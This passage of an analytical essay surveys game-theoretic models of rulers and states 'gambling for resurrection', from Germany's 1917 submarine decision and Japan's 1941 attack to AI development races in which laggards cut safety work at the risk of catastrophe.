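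In this account, the citizens themselves create the floor on the ruler's losses by punishing a small defeat as harshly as a large one. They could remove it by making the punishment grow with the loss, but a democracy has few lawful ways to punish a ruler beyond voting them out.

### A gamble that everyone can see

Downs and Rocke's argument depends on the ruler knowing things the citizens do not, which suggests that better-informed citizens might prevent the problem. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that a ruler can have the same incentive to gamble even when nobody has private information. Their argument also doesn't assume that some rulers are naturally bolder than others.

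Their rulers need the support of more than half of a selectorate, the group of people who have a say in whether the ruler stays. Each member is more likely to support the ruler if the conflict ends well. If $n$ members decide independently and each supports the ruler with probability $s$, then approximately

$$P(\text{stays in office}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(s-\tfrac{1}{2})}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}\right)$$

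where $\Phi$ is the same bell-curve function as in the race between two states. (Goemans and Fey leave out the denominator, which makes the curve flatter but keeps its shape.) With 200 members, the ruler's chance of staying is about 0.2% if each member's support is 40% likely, 8% at 45%, 50% at 50% and 92% at 55%. The result is another S-shaped curve, convex for a ruler who is heading for removal and concave for one who is safe.

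Suppose the outcome of a war runs from 0, total defeat, to 1, total victory, and each member supports the ruler with a probability equal to the outcome. A ruler heading for an outcome of 0.40 is almost sure to lose office. Goemans and Fey let rulers choose any gamble that leaves the average outcome unchanged. This ruler's best gamble has about a 70% chance of ending at 0.57 and a 30% chance of total defeat, which raises the chance of staying in office to about 69%. Even if the gamble lowered the average outcome from 0.40 to 0.30, the ruler could still have about a 51% chance of staying in office.

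The ruler's best gamble therefore aims for a result just good enough to keep the ruler safe, while risking total defeat. Citizens would be better off if they could credibly promise to spare a ruler who accepts a modest defeat. But the ruler knows that they would have no reason to keep the promise once the defeat had happened.

The winning side could prevent the gamble by offering better terms than the military situation warrants. In the model, it does so only if the losing ruler's selectorate is easier to satisfy than the winning ruler's. If the losing ruler needs a larger share than the winning ruler to get the same support, the winning ruler would have to concede too much and prefers to let the other side gamble.

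### Germany's submarine decision of January 1917

Goemans and Fey illustrate this logic with Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. By the end of 1916, German politicians and generals agreed that the country could not hold out much longer. In December the new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded complete restitution and full reparation, terms that British officials knew Germany would reject.

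Germany's rulers needed more from the First World War than Britain's did. They refused to share power with the working class, whose party had become the largest in parliament before the war, so they had to reward the population through victory, with land for settlers and foreign payments in place of higher taxes. Many in the elite feared that a peace without such gains would bring down the monarchy. British politicians could instead reward their workers by extending the vote, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate.

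The submarines might force Britain to negotiate, but they would probably bring the United States into the war. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing gamble. He asked where Germany would be if the admirals were wrong. The Admiralty asked in return where he expected to be in autumn if the submarines stayed unused and an exhausted Germany had to beg for peace. On 8 January the army's chief, Paul von Hindenburg, noted, "We count upon war with America". The emperor approved the campaign the next day. The United States declared war in April, and the monarchy fell in November 1918.

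The case fits the model well, but it is only one case, and Goemans and Fey say they picked it deliberately. If the generals believed the navy's promise to weaken Britain before American troops could arrive, they may have thought the campaign improved Germany's average prospects, which would explain their choice without a convex payoff. But the Admiralty's answer to Bethmann Hollweg suggests otherwise, because in it the Admiralty defended the plan by citing the lack of alternatives, not the odds of success.

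It is harder to establish whose payoff the decision served. A selfless patriot who thought Germany was finished either way might also have approved the submarines. Goemans and Fey counter that reading by citing the historian Hans Gatzke, who wrote that most beneficiaries of the regime saw losing their privileges as at least as vital a threat as military defeat.

### How rulers fare after wars

Goemans had made a broader version of the argument in *War and Punishment* (2000), a book that compares Germany, Russia, France and Britain in the First World War. Democratic rulers tend to lose office after a modest defeat but keep their freedom and their lives, so they still have something to protect. Highly repressive dictators can often survive a modest defeat by force. Rulers of regimes in between, such as imperial Germany and Russia, can neither leave office safely nor hold on to it by force.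 They face exile, prison or death whether the defeat is modest or disastrous, so they have the most to gain from prolonging a losing war.

Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, used hazard models, which estimate how events change the risk of losing office over time. Gottfried and Trager report that the study found rulers ran no higher risk of removal after wars than after crises. Since a war always destroys something of value to the states that fight it, this finding supports the idea that rulers and states have different payoffs. Gottfried and Trager also caution that rulers may enter mainly those wars that they expect to survive politically, in which case the data would understate the danger of war to a ruler picked at random.

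In a later book, *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans distinguished between regular removal, such as through an election, and forcible removal through a coup or revolution. They argued that rulers who expect to be removed by force have much to gain from a conflict and little to lose, while the reverse is true of rulers who expect a regular departure, and they found support for this in more than 80 years of data. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) reached a related result with a bargaining model, in which rulers make concessions more readily if the outcome of a dispute has little effect on their tenure and losing office has mild consequences.

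These studies mostly concern how wars begin. Prorok (2013), in *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, studied wars already under way, using original data on government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. Prorok compared culpable leaders, whom their supporters and opponents hold responsible for the war, with leaders who can more easily avoid blame, for instance because they inherited the war. Culpable leaders were more likely to be punished if they performed poorly. They also made fewer concessions, and wars were less likely to end while they were in charge.

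Culpable leaders' wars also ended more often in either total defeat or major victory. This is the most telling of Prorok's findings, because we would expect risk-takers to have more of both, while incompetence alone would produce more defeats but not more victories. Conviction could also explain the pattern, since culpable leaders may believe more strongly in their cause, and a leader who refuses to compromise for that reason would also fight until one side won outright. Prorok addressed such differences partly by matching culpable leaders with otherwise similar leaders who weren't culpable.

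The two explanations are hard to separate in the Angolan civil war. Jonas Savimbi led the rebel movement UNITA into peace agreements in 1991 and 1994, and the fighting resumed after both. Government troops killed Savimbi in February 2002, and UNITA's remaining commanders signed a ceasefire within weeks. Prorok attributes much of this to Savimbi's vulnerability to punishment. But UNITA was also close to military collapse by 2002, so its commanders had less bargaining power than Savimbi had in the 1990s.

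A ruler's freedom to gamble has limits too. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) argues that wars that serve a ruler against the public interest can be long or intense, but not both. The ruler has to persuade people that fighting on is good for the country, and heavy casualties make that harder. Eventually somebody ignores the ruler's orders or replaces him or her.

### Can a whole state face the same payoff?

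Weisiger traces the longest and deadliest wars to a different cause, the fear of decline. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger may fight now because it cannot trust the rival to be generous later. Weisiger calculates that 10% of the wars between states in the past two centuries were both long and intense, and that these wars account for 86% of battle deaths.

Fighting out of fear of decline doesn't require a convex payoff, though it may look like gambling for resurrection. Suppose a state holds 50 of some disputed 100 today and expects to hold only 20 once its rival has grown. If a war now would leave it with 30 on average after costs, a state with a linear payoff fights, because 30 is more than the 20 it expects to have later, even though it is less than the 50 it has today. If the war would leave it with only 15 on average, a linear payoff gives it no reason to fight, and it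 would need some other reason, such as a floor or a jump in value.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, criticise the usual account of such preventive wars because it doesn't explain how costly fighting solves the problem of trust. A war helps a declining state only if it stops the decline or changes what the rival can later demand.

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the best-known candidate for a national gamble. That summer, the United States cut off oil exports to Japan, which imported most of its oil from there. The Japanese navy had reserves for about two years at most. To get the oil back, Japan would have had to give up much of what it had conquered in China. The chief of the naval staff, Osami Nagano, compared the country to a gravely ill patient who would slowly decline without an operation and might die during one. Many of Japan's commanders doubted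 they could win a long war against an economy several times the size of their own.

Weisiger counts the Pacific war among the wars caused by fear of decline, and Nagano's comparison fits that view. Goemans and Fey suggest that their own mechanism may have been at work, but they do not trace the decision in detail. The Japanese government also had domestic reasons for fear. Officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932 and several senior statesmen in 1936, and a cabinet that ordered the army out of China could have expected similar violence.

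I doubt that Japan as a whole had little left to lose in 1941. Without the war it would have lost its empire and its standing as a great power, but by fighting it lost both anyway, along with roughly three million lives, most of its large cities and, for several years, its independence. An ordinary Japanese family had a great deal to lose from the gamble. The leaders who chose war spoke as if national decline and national ruin were much the same. They may have honestly believed this, or it may have looked that way to them because their careers and lives depended on the empire.

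A whole state can have a floor on its losses if the alternative to the gamble is its destruction, for instance when an invader intends to exterminate the population. In most other defeats, things could get considerably worse for the people who live there. States therefore have convex payoffs less often than rulers do, at least judging by actual consequences rather than by what the government believes.

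### Less than a fair share

Voters' reactions to a bad deal can also give a ruler a convex payoff, even without any threat of a coup. In 2012, Gottfried and Trager asked 2,500 American adults about a dispute between the United States and Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. They randomly varied how aggressively the Russian leader spoke, whether the dispute ended in a settlement or a war, and how much of the territory each side received. They asked respondents whether they approved of how the American president had handled the dispute.

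Approval rose from 29% when the United States got none of the territory to 80% when it got half. Most of the increase came as the share approached half, so the curve was convex below an equal split. A coin toss between nothing and half would bring a president average approval of about 55%, more than a guaranteed quarter would. A president who cares about approval and can get only a quarter through negotiation therefore has a reason to gamble.

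In this experiment, voters' approval of their president fell as the United States' share rose above half, down to 66% when it got everything. This counts against the assumption that the public would reward a race for dominance. Aggressive language from the Russian leader lowered approval of compromises that gave the United States less than half, and raised approval after a successful war by 18 percentage points.

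Gottfried and Trager expected an equal split to seem fair because the dispute was over a new resource to which neither side had a better claim. Voters might judge the gains from a technology differently if one country had done most of the work. Approval is also only a rough guide to whether a ruler stays in office, and the experiment gives no evidence about rulers who answer to a party committee or an army.

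### A ruler who falls behind in an AI race

If rulers' payoffs drive the decision, a state may gamble in an AI race even if its government doesn't expect the winner to take everything. Coming second might do the country little harm, such as a few years of buying AI systems from abroad. But a ruler who would lose office over it still has a reason to take risks that are bad for the country.

In the earlier example, risky research raises the chance of winning by about 16 percentage points for a laggard two units behind, but brings a 10% chance of disaster. The state should decline if a disaster would be much worse than defeat. But a ruler who stays in office only if the state wins should accept unless the disaster would hurt them, beyond the loss of office, by more than about 1.6 times what the office is worth to them. Many disasters would hurt a ruler much less than that if the ruler had a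 guarded residence and could blame a successor. A disaster that killed everyone would exceed that threshold, so the ruler's incentives explain recklessness about accidents better than recklessness about extinction.

Timing also affects the incentive to gamble. A ruler who will leave office before the winner is known can't save their job by winning, but can leave a later disaster to a successor. Falling behind also threatens a ruler's job only if citizens notice it. In a war they can follow the front line on a map, but they largely have to guess at the state of a rival's secret AI programme. A guess can be enough to create political pressure, even if it is wrong. In the 1960 American presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy attacked the incumbent party over a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist.

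Secrecy may also weaken the check Weisiger describes. Skipping safety tests produces no casualty lists, so citizens could keep believing the programme was in the national interest until something went badly wrong.

Nobody has shown that rulers would lose office for coming second in AI. A survey experiment could test part of this by randomly telling respondents that their country finished second after careful work, or that it took risks and either won, lost or caused an accident. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) used such a design for war, comparing approval of presidents who backed down from a threat with approval of those who fought and lost. Rulers in an AI race would have the strongest incentive to gamble if voters disliked a careful second place about as much as a reckless failure, and much preferred a reckless victory to both. If voters punished accidents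 far more harshly than second place, a ruler who wanted to stay in office would have good reason to be careful.

For governments that don't depend on voters, the evidence would have to come from officials' careers and government archives. Researchers could check whether officials lose their posts after a rival's breakthrough. They could also check whether officials who publicly promised to win the race take more risks than successors who inherited the programme, as Prorok's comparison of culpable and other leaders would suggest. Records of internal debates would be better evidence. Goemans and Fey could make their case about 1917 because German officials had written down what they thought a disappointing peace would do to the monarchy.

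## When losing the race is thought as bad as a shared disaster

Germany's rulers gambled in 1917 partly because they expected a disappointing peace to ruin them almost as surely as a lost war. Similarly, a government in an AI race that expects the winner to take everything might think a disaster for both sides would hardly be worse for its whole country than defeat. How much risk it accepts depends heavily on that comparison.

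### When a gamble pays

Suppose a state values winning the race safely at 1 and total defeat at 0. If a rival wins safely instead, the state loses the winner's advantage, $W$, and is left with $1-W$. $W$ can be anything from 0 (it doesn't matter who wins) to 1 (the winner takes all). A disaster that strikes everyone, such as losing control of a superintelligence, is worth $-C$, so $C$ is how much worse the disaster is than total defeat, in units of the value of winning.

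A careful state finishes first with probability $p$. If it gambles by cutting safety work, that probability rises to $q$, but if it then does finish first, it causes a disaster with probability $d$. Assume for now that its rival is always careful. The state's average payoffs are

$$\text{careful: } p + (1-p)(1-W) \qquad \text{gamble: } q\,[1-d(1+C)] + (1-q)(1-W)$$

and the gamble has the higher payoff if

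$$W(q-p) > q\,d\,(1+C)$$

The left side is the extra chance of finishing first, multiplied by the value of finishing first. On the right, $qd$ is the chance that the gamble ends in disaster. In a disaster, the state loses $1+C$, because it loses a victory worth 1 and ends up worse off than in total defeat by $C$.

The laggard two units behind could raise its chance of finishing first from about 2% to 20% with risky research. If it believes the winner takes all, it should accept any disaster risk below $0.9/(1+C)$.

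| Disaster cost $C$ | Highest disaster risk the laggard accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 3 | 22.5% |
| 9 | 9% |
| 99 | 0.9% |

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They could do so without thinking defeat as bad as extinction. In this example, a 10% risk is acceptable at any $C$ below 8.

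The same laggard turned down a 10% risk when $C$ was only 2 in the earlier example, where the disaster could happen before anyone had finished. Here it can happen only if the laggard finishes first, which has a one-in-five chance. The assumption that only a finished system can cause a disaster fits an AI that becomes dangerous only once it is superintelligent. If half-finished systems can also cause one, the laggard has less reason to gamble than the table suggests.

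### Defeat as the floor

If $W$ is 1 and $C$ is 0, a safe victory is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. The condition then reduces to $q(1-d) > p$, so the state cares only about its chance of winning safely. Suppose that a laggard that gambles and wins the race causes a disaster 80% of the time. Without the gamble, it wins 2% of the time and its rival wins safely the other 98%. With the gamble, it wins safely 4% of the time, causes a disaster 16% of the time and loses to its rival 80% of the time. It therefore gambles, even though this raises the risk of disaster by 16 percentage points and its chance of winning safely by only 2.

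The insolvent bank's shareholders got nothing whether the bank closed or lost its bet. The lagging state's government likewise treats defeat and disaster as equally bad, though no creditor absorbs its losses. It does so only because it thinks its people would be no worse off after a disaster than under the rival's rule.

A winner-take-all belief doesn't imply that losing is as bad as a shared disaster. It compares victory with defeat, which makes $W$ equal to 1, but $C$ can still take any value. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, feared defeat greatly but feared disaster far more. Polborn (2025) recalls in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that when Compton heard a nuclear explosion might set off the oceans, he thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

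Compton later settled on a limit, and was willing to proceed if the chance of destroying the earth was below about three in a million. For a laggard with the odds in the table, that limit would imply a $C$ of about 300,000. The same laggard with a $C$ of 0 would accept a risk 300,000 times as high. (Polborn calls it pure fantasy that anyone could have calculated the risk so exactly, since the physicists might have chosen the wrong model.)

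$C$ also depends on who is deciding. It may be much lower for a ruler who would not survive defeat than for most citizens.

### A model in which the floor is an assumption

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced what became the standard model of an AI race in which developers trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that the project succeeds equals the winning team's safety level, and otherwise it ends in disaster, so a safety level of 0.2 means an 80% risk of disaster. The other teams' safety levels affect only who wins.

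A successful project is worth 1 to the team that builds it, a disaster is worth 0, and another team's success is worth $1-e$. Armstrong and colleagues call $e$ enmity and let it range from 0 to 1.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity (or 1, if that is lower). The reason lies in what the second team could do. Call the lead $\Delta$ and the top team's safety level $s$. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety level below $s-\Delta$, so overtaking is worth at most $s-\Delta$ to it. Staying behind is worth $s(1-e)$. The top team chooses the highest safety level at which overtaking isn't worthwhile, which gives

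$$s-\Delta = s(1-e) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

With a lead of 0.2, the top team's safety level is 0.2 when enmity is 1 and 0.4 when enmity is 0.5. The laggard never gambles in this equilibrium. The leader cuts its own safety because the laggard would otherwise cut safety to get ahead, so any disaster comes from the leader's AI.

The danger is large on average too. For two teams with capabilities drawn between 0 and 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 67% chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 and 42% at 0.5. If neither team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the chance falls to 50% at an enmity of 1 and to zero at 0.5. They found this surprising, since we usually expect more information to help prevent accidents.

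At an enmity of 1, the second team would accept almost certain disaster for a tiny chance of success. This follows from the values in the model, where enmity corresponds to $W$ and $C$ is fixed at 0 because a disaster is worth 0. By assumption, then, losing is as bad as a disaster for a team that thinks the winner takes all.

It is easy to put $C$ back in. The second team now loses more from a disaster, and the same calculation gives a safety level of

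$$s=\frac{\Delta(1+C)}{W}$$

In a winner-take-all race with a lead of 0.2 and $W$ at 1, the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 when $C$ is 0 to 0.6 when $C$ is 2, and to complete safety when $C$ is 4.

Strictly speaking, the original model can describe these cautious states as well, because choices depend only on the ratio $W/(1+C)$. A state with a $W$ of 1 and a $C$ of 4 makes the same choices as a team with an enmity of 0.2. So the mathematics is general enough, but the word "enmity" is easy to misread. Somebody who expects the winner to take all might set enmity to 1 without noticing that this also makes conquest as bad as extinction. (Armstrong and colleagues leave aside enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.)

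### Letting the cost of disaster vary

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues made $C$ a separate variable in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). They point out that a model without it treats an uncontrolled superintelligence as no worse than subordination to a rival.

Their two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins causes a disaster 15% of the time, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses and wins is completely safe. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

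$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the capability gap and $\sigma$ is technological uncertainty. (Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity.) Low uncertainty means high decisiveness, since a small lead is then enough to make victory very likely. If only one state races, its chances improve.

With a gap of 0.2, uncertainty of 0.1 and $W$ at 1, the formulas give these thresholds for $C$:

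| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The laggard stops racing once $C$ reaches | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| The leader stops racing once $C$ reaches | below 0, so it always pauses | 1.4 |

If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The laggard will pause too only if a disaster would be worse than defeat by at least 3.6 times the value of winning. The leader has less to gain from racing because it already wins 88% of the time if both pause.

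Below a $C$ of 1.4, both states race. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, both pause. The threshold of 16.4 applies only if the leader races, but a leader with the same $C$ as the laggard would already have paused at a much lower value. A leader that took the danger less seriously than the laggard might still race, but the model gives both states the same $C$.

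More uncertainty makes it easier to stop the laggard from cutting safety, because doing so then improves its chances of winning by less. If $\sigma$ doubles to 0.2, the laggard's two thresholds fall to about 1.6 and 3.6.

These numbers are illustrative, and some of the assumptions are debatable. The model uses one number, 15%, for both the risk a racing state takes and the speed it gains, whereas a real shortcut might save a lot of time at little risk, or the reverse. Even when both states pause, one of them still wins the race, usually the leader. The laggard is therefore choosing between a gamble and a slow, safe defeat, which helps explain why it is so much harder to stop from racing.

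### Why a worse disaster might not deter anyone

The option-pricing model in which the danger cancels out seems to give the opposite result. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, considers two states that can deploy AGI at a cost of $I$. The prize is $V$, the AGI is safe with probability $\pi$, and an unsafe one costs both states $D$. If the state that deploys first takes the whole prize, then

$$\text{deploy: } \pi V-(1-\pi)D-I \qquad \text{wait: } -(1-\pi)D$$

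Subtracting one payoff from the other removes $D$, so a state deploys whenever $V$ exceeds $I/\pi$. It breaks even only if $V$ reaches $(I+(1-\pi)D)/\pi$. Tan's suicide region lies between these two values, where a state deploys even though it expects a net loss.

Suppose $\pi$ is 80%, $I$ is 8 and $D$ is 100. A state deploys for any prize above 10 but needs a prize of 35 to break even. With a prize of 20, it expects to lose 12 if it deploys and 20 if it waits, so it deploys. If $D$ rises to 400, the state still deploys for any prize above 10, but the break-even prize rises to 110. In this version of the model, a worse disaster therefore doesn't lead to more racing, but it enlarges the suicide region, where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

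Tan gets a different result from Roussel and colleagues because a state that waits is just as exposed to disaster as one that deploys. Waiting also gives no extra time for safety research, since the rival deploys immediately. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where both sides survive if neither attacks. With the same numbers, the prize that would justify a nuclear first strike is 35 when $D$ is 100 and rises with $D$.

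We can put a dangerous rival into the gamble condition too. If the rival causes a disaster with probability $r$ when it finishes first, then at $W=1$ the gamble pays if

$$(q-p)(1+rC) > q\,d\,(1+C)$$

The gamble adds a chance $qd$ of a disaster caused by the gambler and removes a chance $(q-p)r$ of one caused by the rival. A higher $C$ makes the gamble less attractive if $qd$ is larger than $(q-p)r$ and more attractive if it is smaller, so fear of disaster restrains a state only when its gamble makes a disaster more likely overall.

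This explains the high threshold in Roussel and colleagues' model for a laggard whose rival is already racing. Racing raises the overall chance of a disaster only from 14.6% to 15.0%, but it raises the laggard's chance of winning from 3% to 12%, so the laggard pauses only if $C$ is above 16.4. Tan's model is the limiting case, in which deploying adds no danger, so no value of $C$ is high enough to deter it.

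A worse disaster really does encourage racing when a state considers itself safer than its rival. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and finds it in AI company leaders who say that they have to stay ahead of less careful competitors. With $\pi_{\text{self}}$ and $\pi_{\text{rival}}$ for the two chances of a safe AGI, the smallest prize worth deploying for becomes

$$V=\frac{I-D(\pi_{\text{self}}-\pi_{\text{rival}})}{\pi_{\text{self}}}$$

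If $D$ is 100 and a state thinks its own AGI would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 75%, this prize falls from 10 to under 4. But the prize rises if the state thinks its own AGI would be the less safe one. A laggard that is cutting corners might rate its own AGI at 70% and a careful leader's at 80%. It would then need a prize of about 26 when $D$ is 100 and about 69 when $D$ is 400. Tan's own equation therefore implies that the prospect of a worse disaster should restrain a laggard that knows it would be the more dangerous developer. Governments may not admit this to themselves, though, because most people probably think their own side is the careful one.

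The two models also differ on the effect of warnings. Roussel and colleagues expect growing concern about loss of control to make a moratorium more attractive. Tan expects even a serious AI accident to have little effect on the race, or to speed it up if states think they are safer than their rivals. An accident would be more likely to slow the race if laggards learned from it how dangerous their own shortcuts were than if it confirmed their fears about other states' shortcuts.

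### Racing at an expected loss

Firms can face the same problem as the two states in Tan's model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of competitors exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they were in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

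The laggard's decision changes in a similar way when its rival is dangerous. Suppose $C$ is 9, $W$ is 1 and the rival causes a disaster 10% of the time if it wins. The laggard's average payoff is −0.86 if it stays careful and −0.72 if it takes a gamble with a 10% risk, which is still far worse than total defeat. The gamble hardly changes the overall chance of a disaster, which goes from 9.8% to 10%. The danger from the rival raises the highest risk that the laggard accepts from 9% to 17%.

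Losses aren't capped in this case, so the laggard counts the full harm of a disaster. But it mostly can't avoid that harm by being careful, because its rival creates nearly all the danger. A leader can therefore weaken a laggard's incentive to gamble by being safe and proving it. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a firm that convincingly commits to slower and safer development should lead its competitors to slow down.

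In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much of the danger comes from the prize and how much from each developer's neglect of the harm it does to others. In the main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. On average, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the original chance of catastrophe is 25%. Gan gets these shares by choosing how strongly labs respond to the prize so that the model reproduces an assumed racing speed. The shares therefore follow from the scenario's assumptions and don't measure how real labs behave. The scenario also has no lab that starts out behind.

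A very high $C$ may not prevent recklessness even between equals. In Polborn's model, the least careful competitor sets the risk for everyone. If the others are already completely reckless, a competitor that holds back loses ground without making anybody safer, so it is always an equilibrium for everyone to be completely reckless. If the contest is decisive enough, this is the only equilibrium, no matter how little the competitors value victory compared with avoiding a disaster.

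Small steps can produce this result. Suppose two equal states each have a $C$ of 9, and either can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70% by adding one percentage point to the shared risk. Taking the step benefits the first state, but the other then does the same, and both are back at 50%. Each further step benefits whichever state takes it until the shared risk reaches about 52%. Starting from complete safety, neither state would have accepted even a 3% risk in a single step for the same gain. The steps could bring both states to a level of risk that only a desperate state would choose outright, though neither is gambling for resurrection, since neither is behind.

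Each step tempts a state only if it ignores how its rival will respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch and react to each other. In the model, the danger grows with the gap between the more advanced firm's capabilities and the progress of safety research. The paper compares two possible equilibria, racing and pacing. Of these, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, both are when it is moderate, and racing no longer is when it is high. A firm can risk pausing because its rival, once alone in front, has its own reasons to avoid a disaster. A severe danger therefore deters racing once more, contrary to Tan's result.

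In that model, pacing means that the leader eventually stops to wait, while a firm that is strictly behind always goes at full speed. Catching up adds no danger there because only the most advanced system creates it. This would not hold for a state that catches up by skipping safety tests. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, as states with secret programmes surely would.

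### Is the race self-defeating?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race are also reasons not to race. It accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. A state that races should then expect its rivals to consider attacking before it finishes. If it finishes, it may lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat the world's armies. Even if it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower everyone else in the country. In the United States, that could end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

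Whether these dangers should stop a state depends on $C$, which is 0 under Katzke and Futerman's own account of how states rank outcomes. They write that a state that cares only about survival regards both domination by an adversary and human extinction as worst cases. In their example, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. The United States builds it, because on this ranking a Chinese superintelligence is as bad as extinction whether or not China keeps control of it.

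The example's conclusion depends on that ranking. If China would also lose control 10% of the time, the United States should hold back once extinction is worse than domination by 1.25 times the value of remaining independent. That condition is easily met for anyone who thinks a dominated country might one day recover. The United States should also hold back, even if $C$ is 0, if it thinks the chance that China will build is below 10%.

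The dangers at home and from the technology itself may not deter a laggard with a $C$ of 0 either. Katzke and Futerman argue convincingly that a leap in capability large enough to overturn the military balance would also be unusually hard to control. But the laggard in the table would accept a 50% risk, or even 80%. Suppose also that victory is worth only half as much because it would destroy democracy. With a $C$ of 0, the laggard still accepts anything up to 90%, because the lower value applies equally to the 20% and 2% chances of victory it is comparing. With a $C$ of 9, its limit would drop from 9% to about 5%. And some governments would not see concentrating power in their own hands as a drawback.

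The danger of war is a better argument against racing, but mainly for the leader. Katzke and Futerman reason that a rival facing permanent subjugation might prefer the risk of escalation and launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories. Their warning to the leader therefore assumes that a laggard might gamble to avoid losing. The same incentive would drive a laggard to cut corners on safety, and the warning gives it no reason to resist.

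Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation is stronger, because the gamble condition compares a gamble with continuing to lose, and if both states stop, neither loses. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. Their conclusion follows from the assumption that states want only security. A reliable pause would give such a state everything it would gain from victory, so even a small risk of disaster makes the pause better.

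A state that also wants to dominate needs more persuading to stop racing. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how high the risk of disaster must be to cancel the benefit of racing alone. With a mutual pause valued at 0, the threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The severity of defeat doesn't affect this threshold, because a state whose rival has stopped isn't facing defeat. It matters only if the state suspects that its rival is still racing.

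Katzke and Futerman think that checks on a rival could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. (The printed table appears to swap the last two.) The state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above 11%. This threshold is low because the example assumes that mutual restraint is ten times as good as a mutual race. If mutual restraint had a payoff of 3 instead of 10, the state would need to be more than 50% sure.

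Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar view of the problem for two firms in *Racing to Ruin*, but are less reassuring about trust. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If the firms see each other's decisions only after a delay, and each strongly suspects that the other might never stop, both keep going until disaster strikes. If that suspicion is moderate, they might stop at once or never. Faster monitoring can make matters worse for a while, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

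A laggard's incentives also depend on what an agreement offers it. A pause that nobody expects to end removes the near-certain defeat that made the gamble attractive, so the laggard might be the keenest to sign. If the agreement only slows both states down, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader stays ahead and the laggard still expects to lose. It then has the same reason to cheat as it had to gamble without an agreement, unless it thinks a disaster would be much worse than defeat.

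## How far behind a state must be before a gamble pays

Even a state that believes the winner takes all has little reason to gamble if the gamble almost never wins. Risky research raises the chance of winning from 2% to 20% for a state two units behind, but only from nearly zero to 0.2% for a state eight units behind. A state that far behind may still be tempted, depending on when the gamble can cause a disaster.

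The gamble condition assumed that only a finished AI can cause one, so a hopeless laggard, which will probably never finish, has little to fear from cutting safety. Suppose instead that the gamble causes a disaster with probability $\delta$ before anyone has won, for example because a half-finished system escapes its developers' control, and otherwise wins with probability $q$. If the winner takes all and a careful laggard wins with probability $p$, the gamble pays if

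$$(1-\delta)\,q-\delta C>p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta<\frac{q-p}{q+C}$$

The table compares the two cases for a state with a $C$ of 9 and a careful rival.

| Units behind | Chance of winning with safe research | Chance of winning with risky research | Highest disaster risk accepted if only a finished AI is dangerous | Highest disaster risk accepted if the danger comes earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
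| 0 | 50% | 43% | none | none |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 20% | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 6.7% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 6 | practically 0 | 1.5% | 10% | 0.2% |
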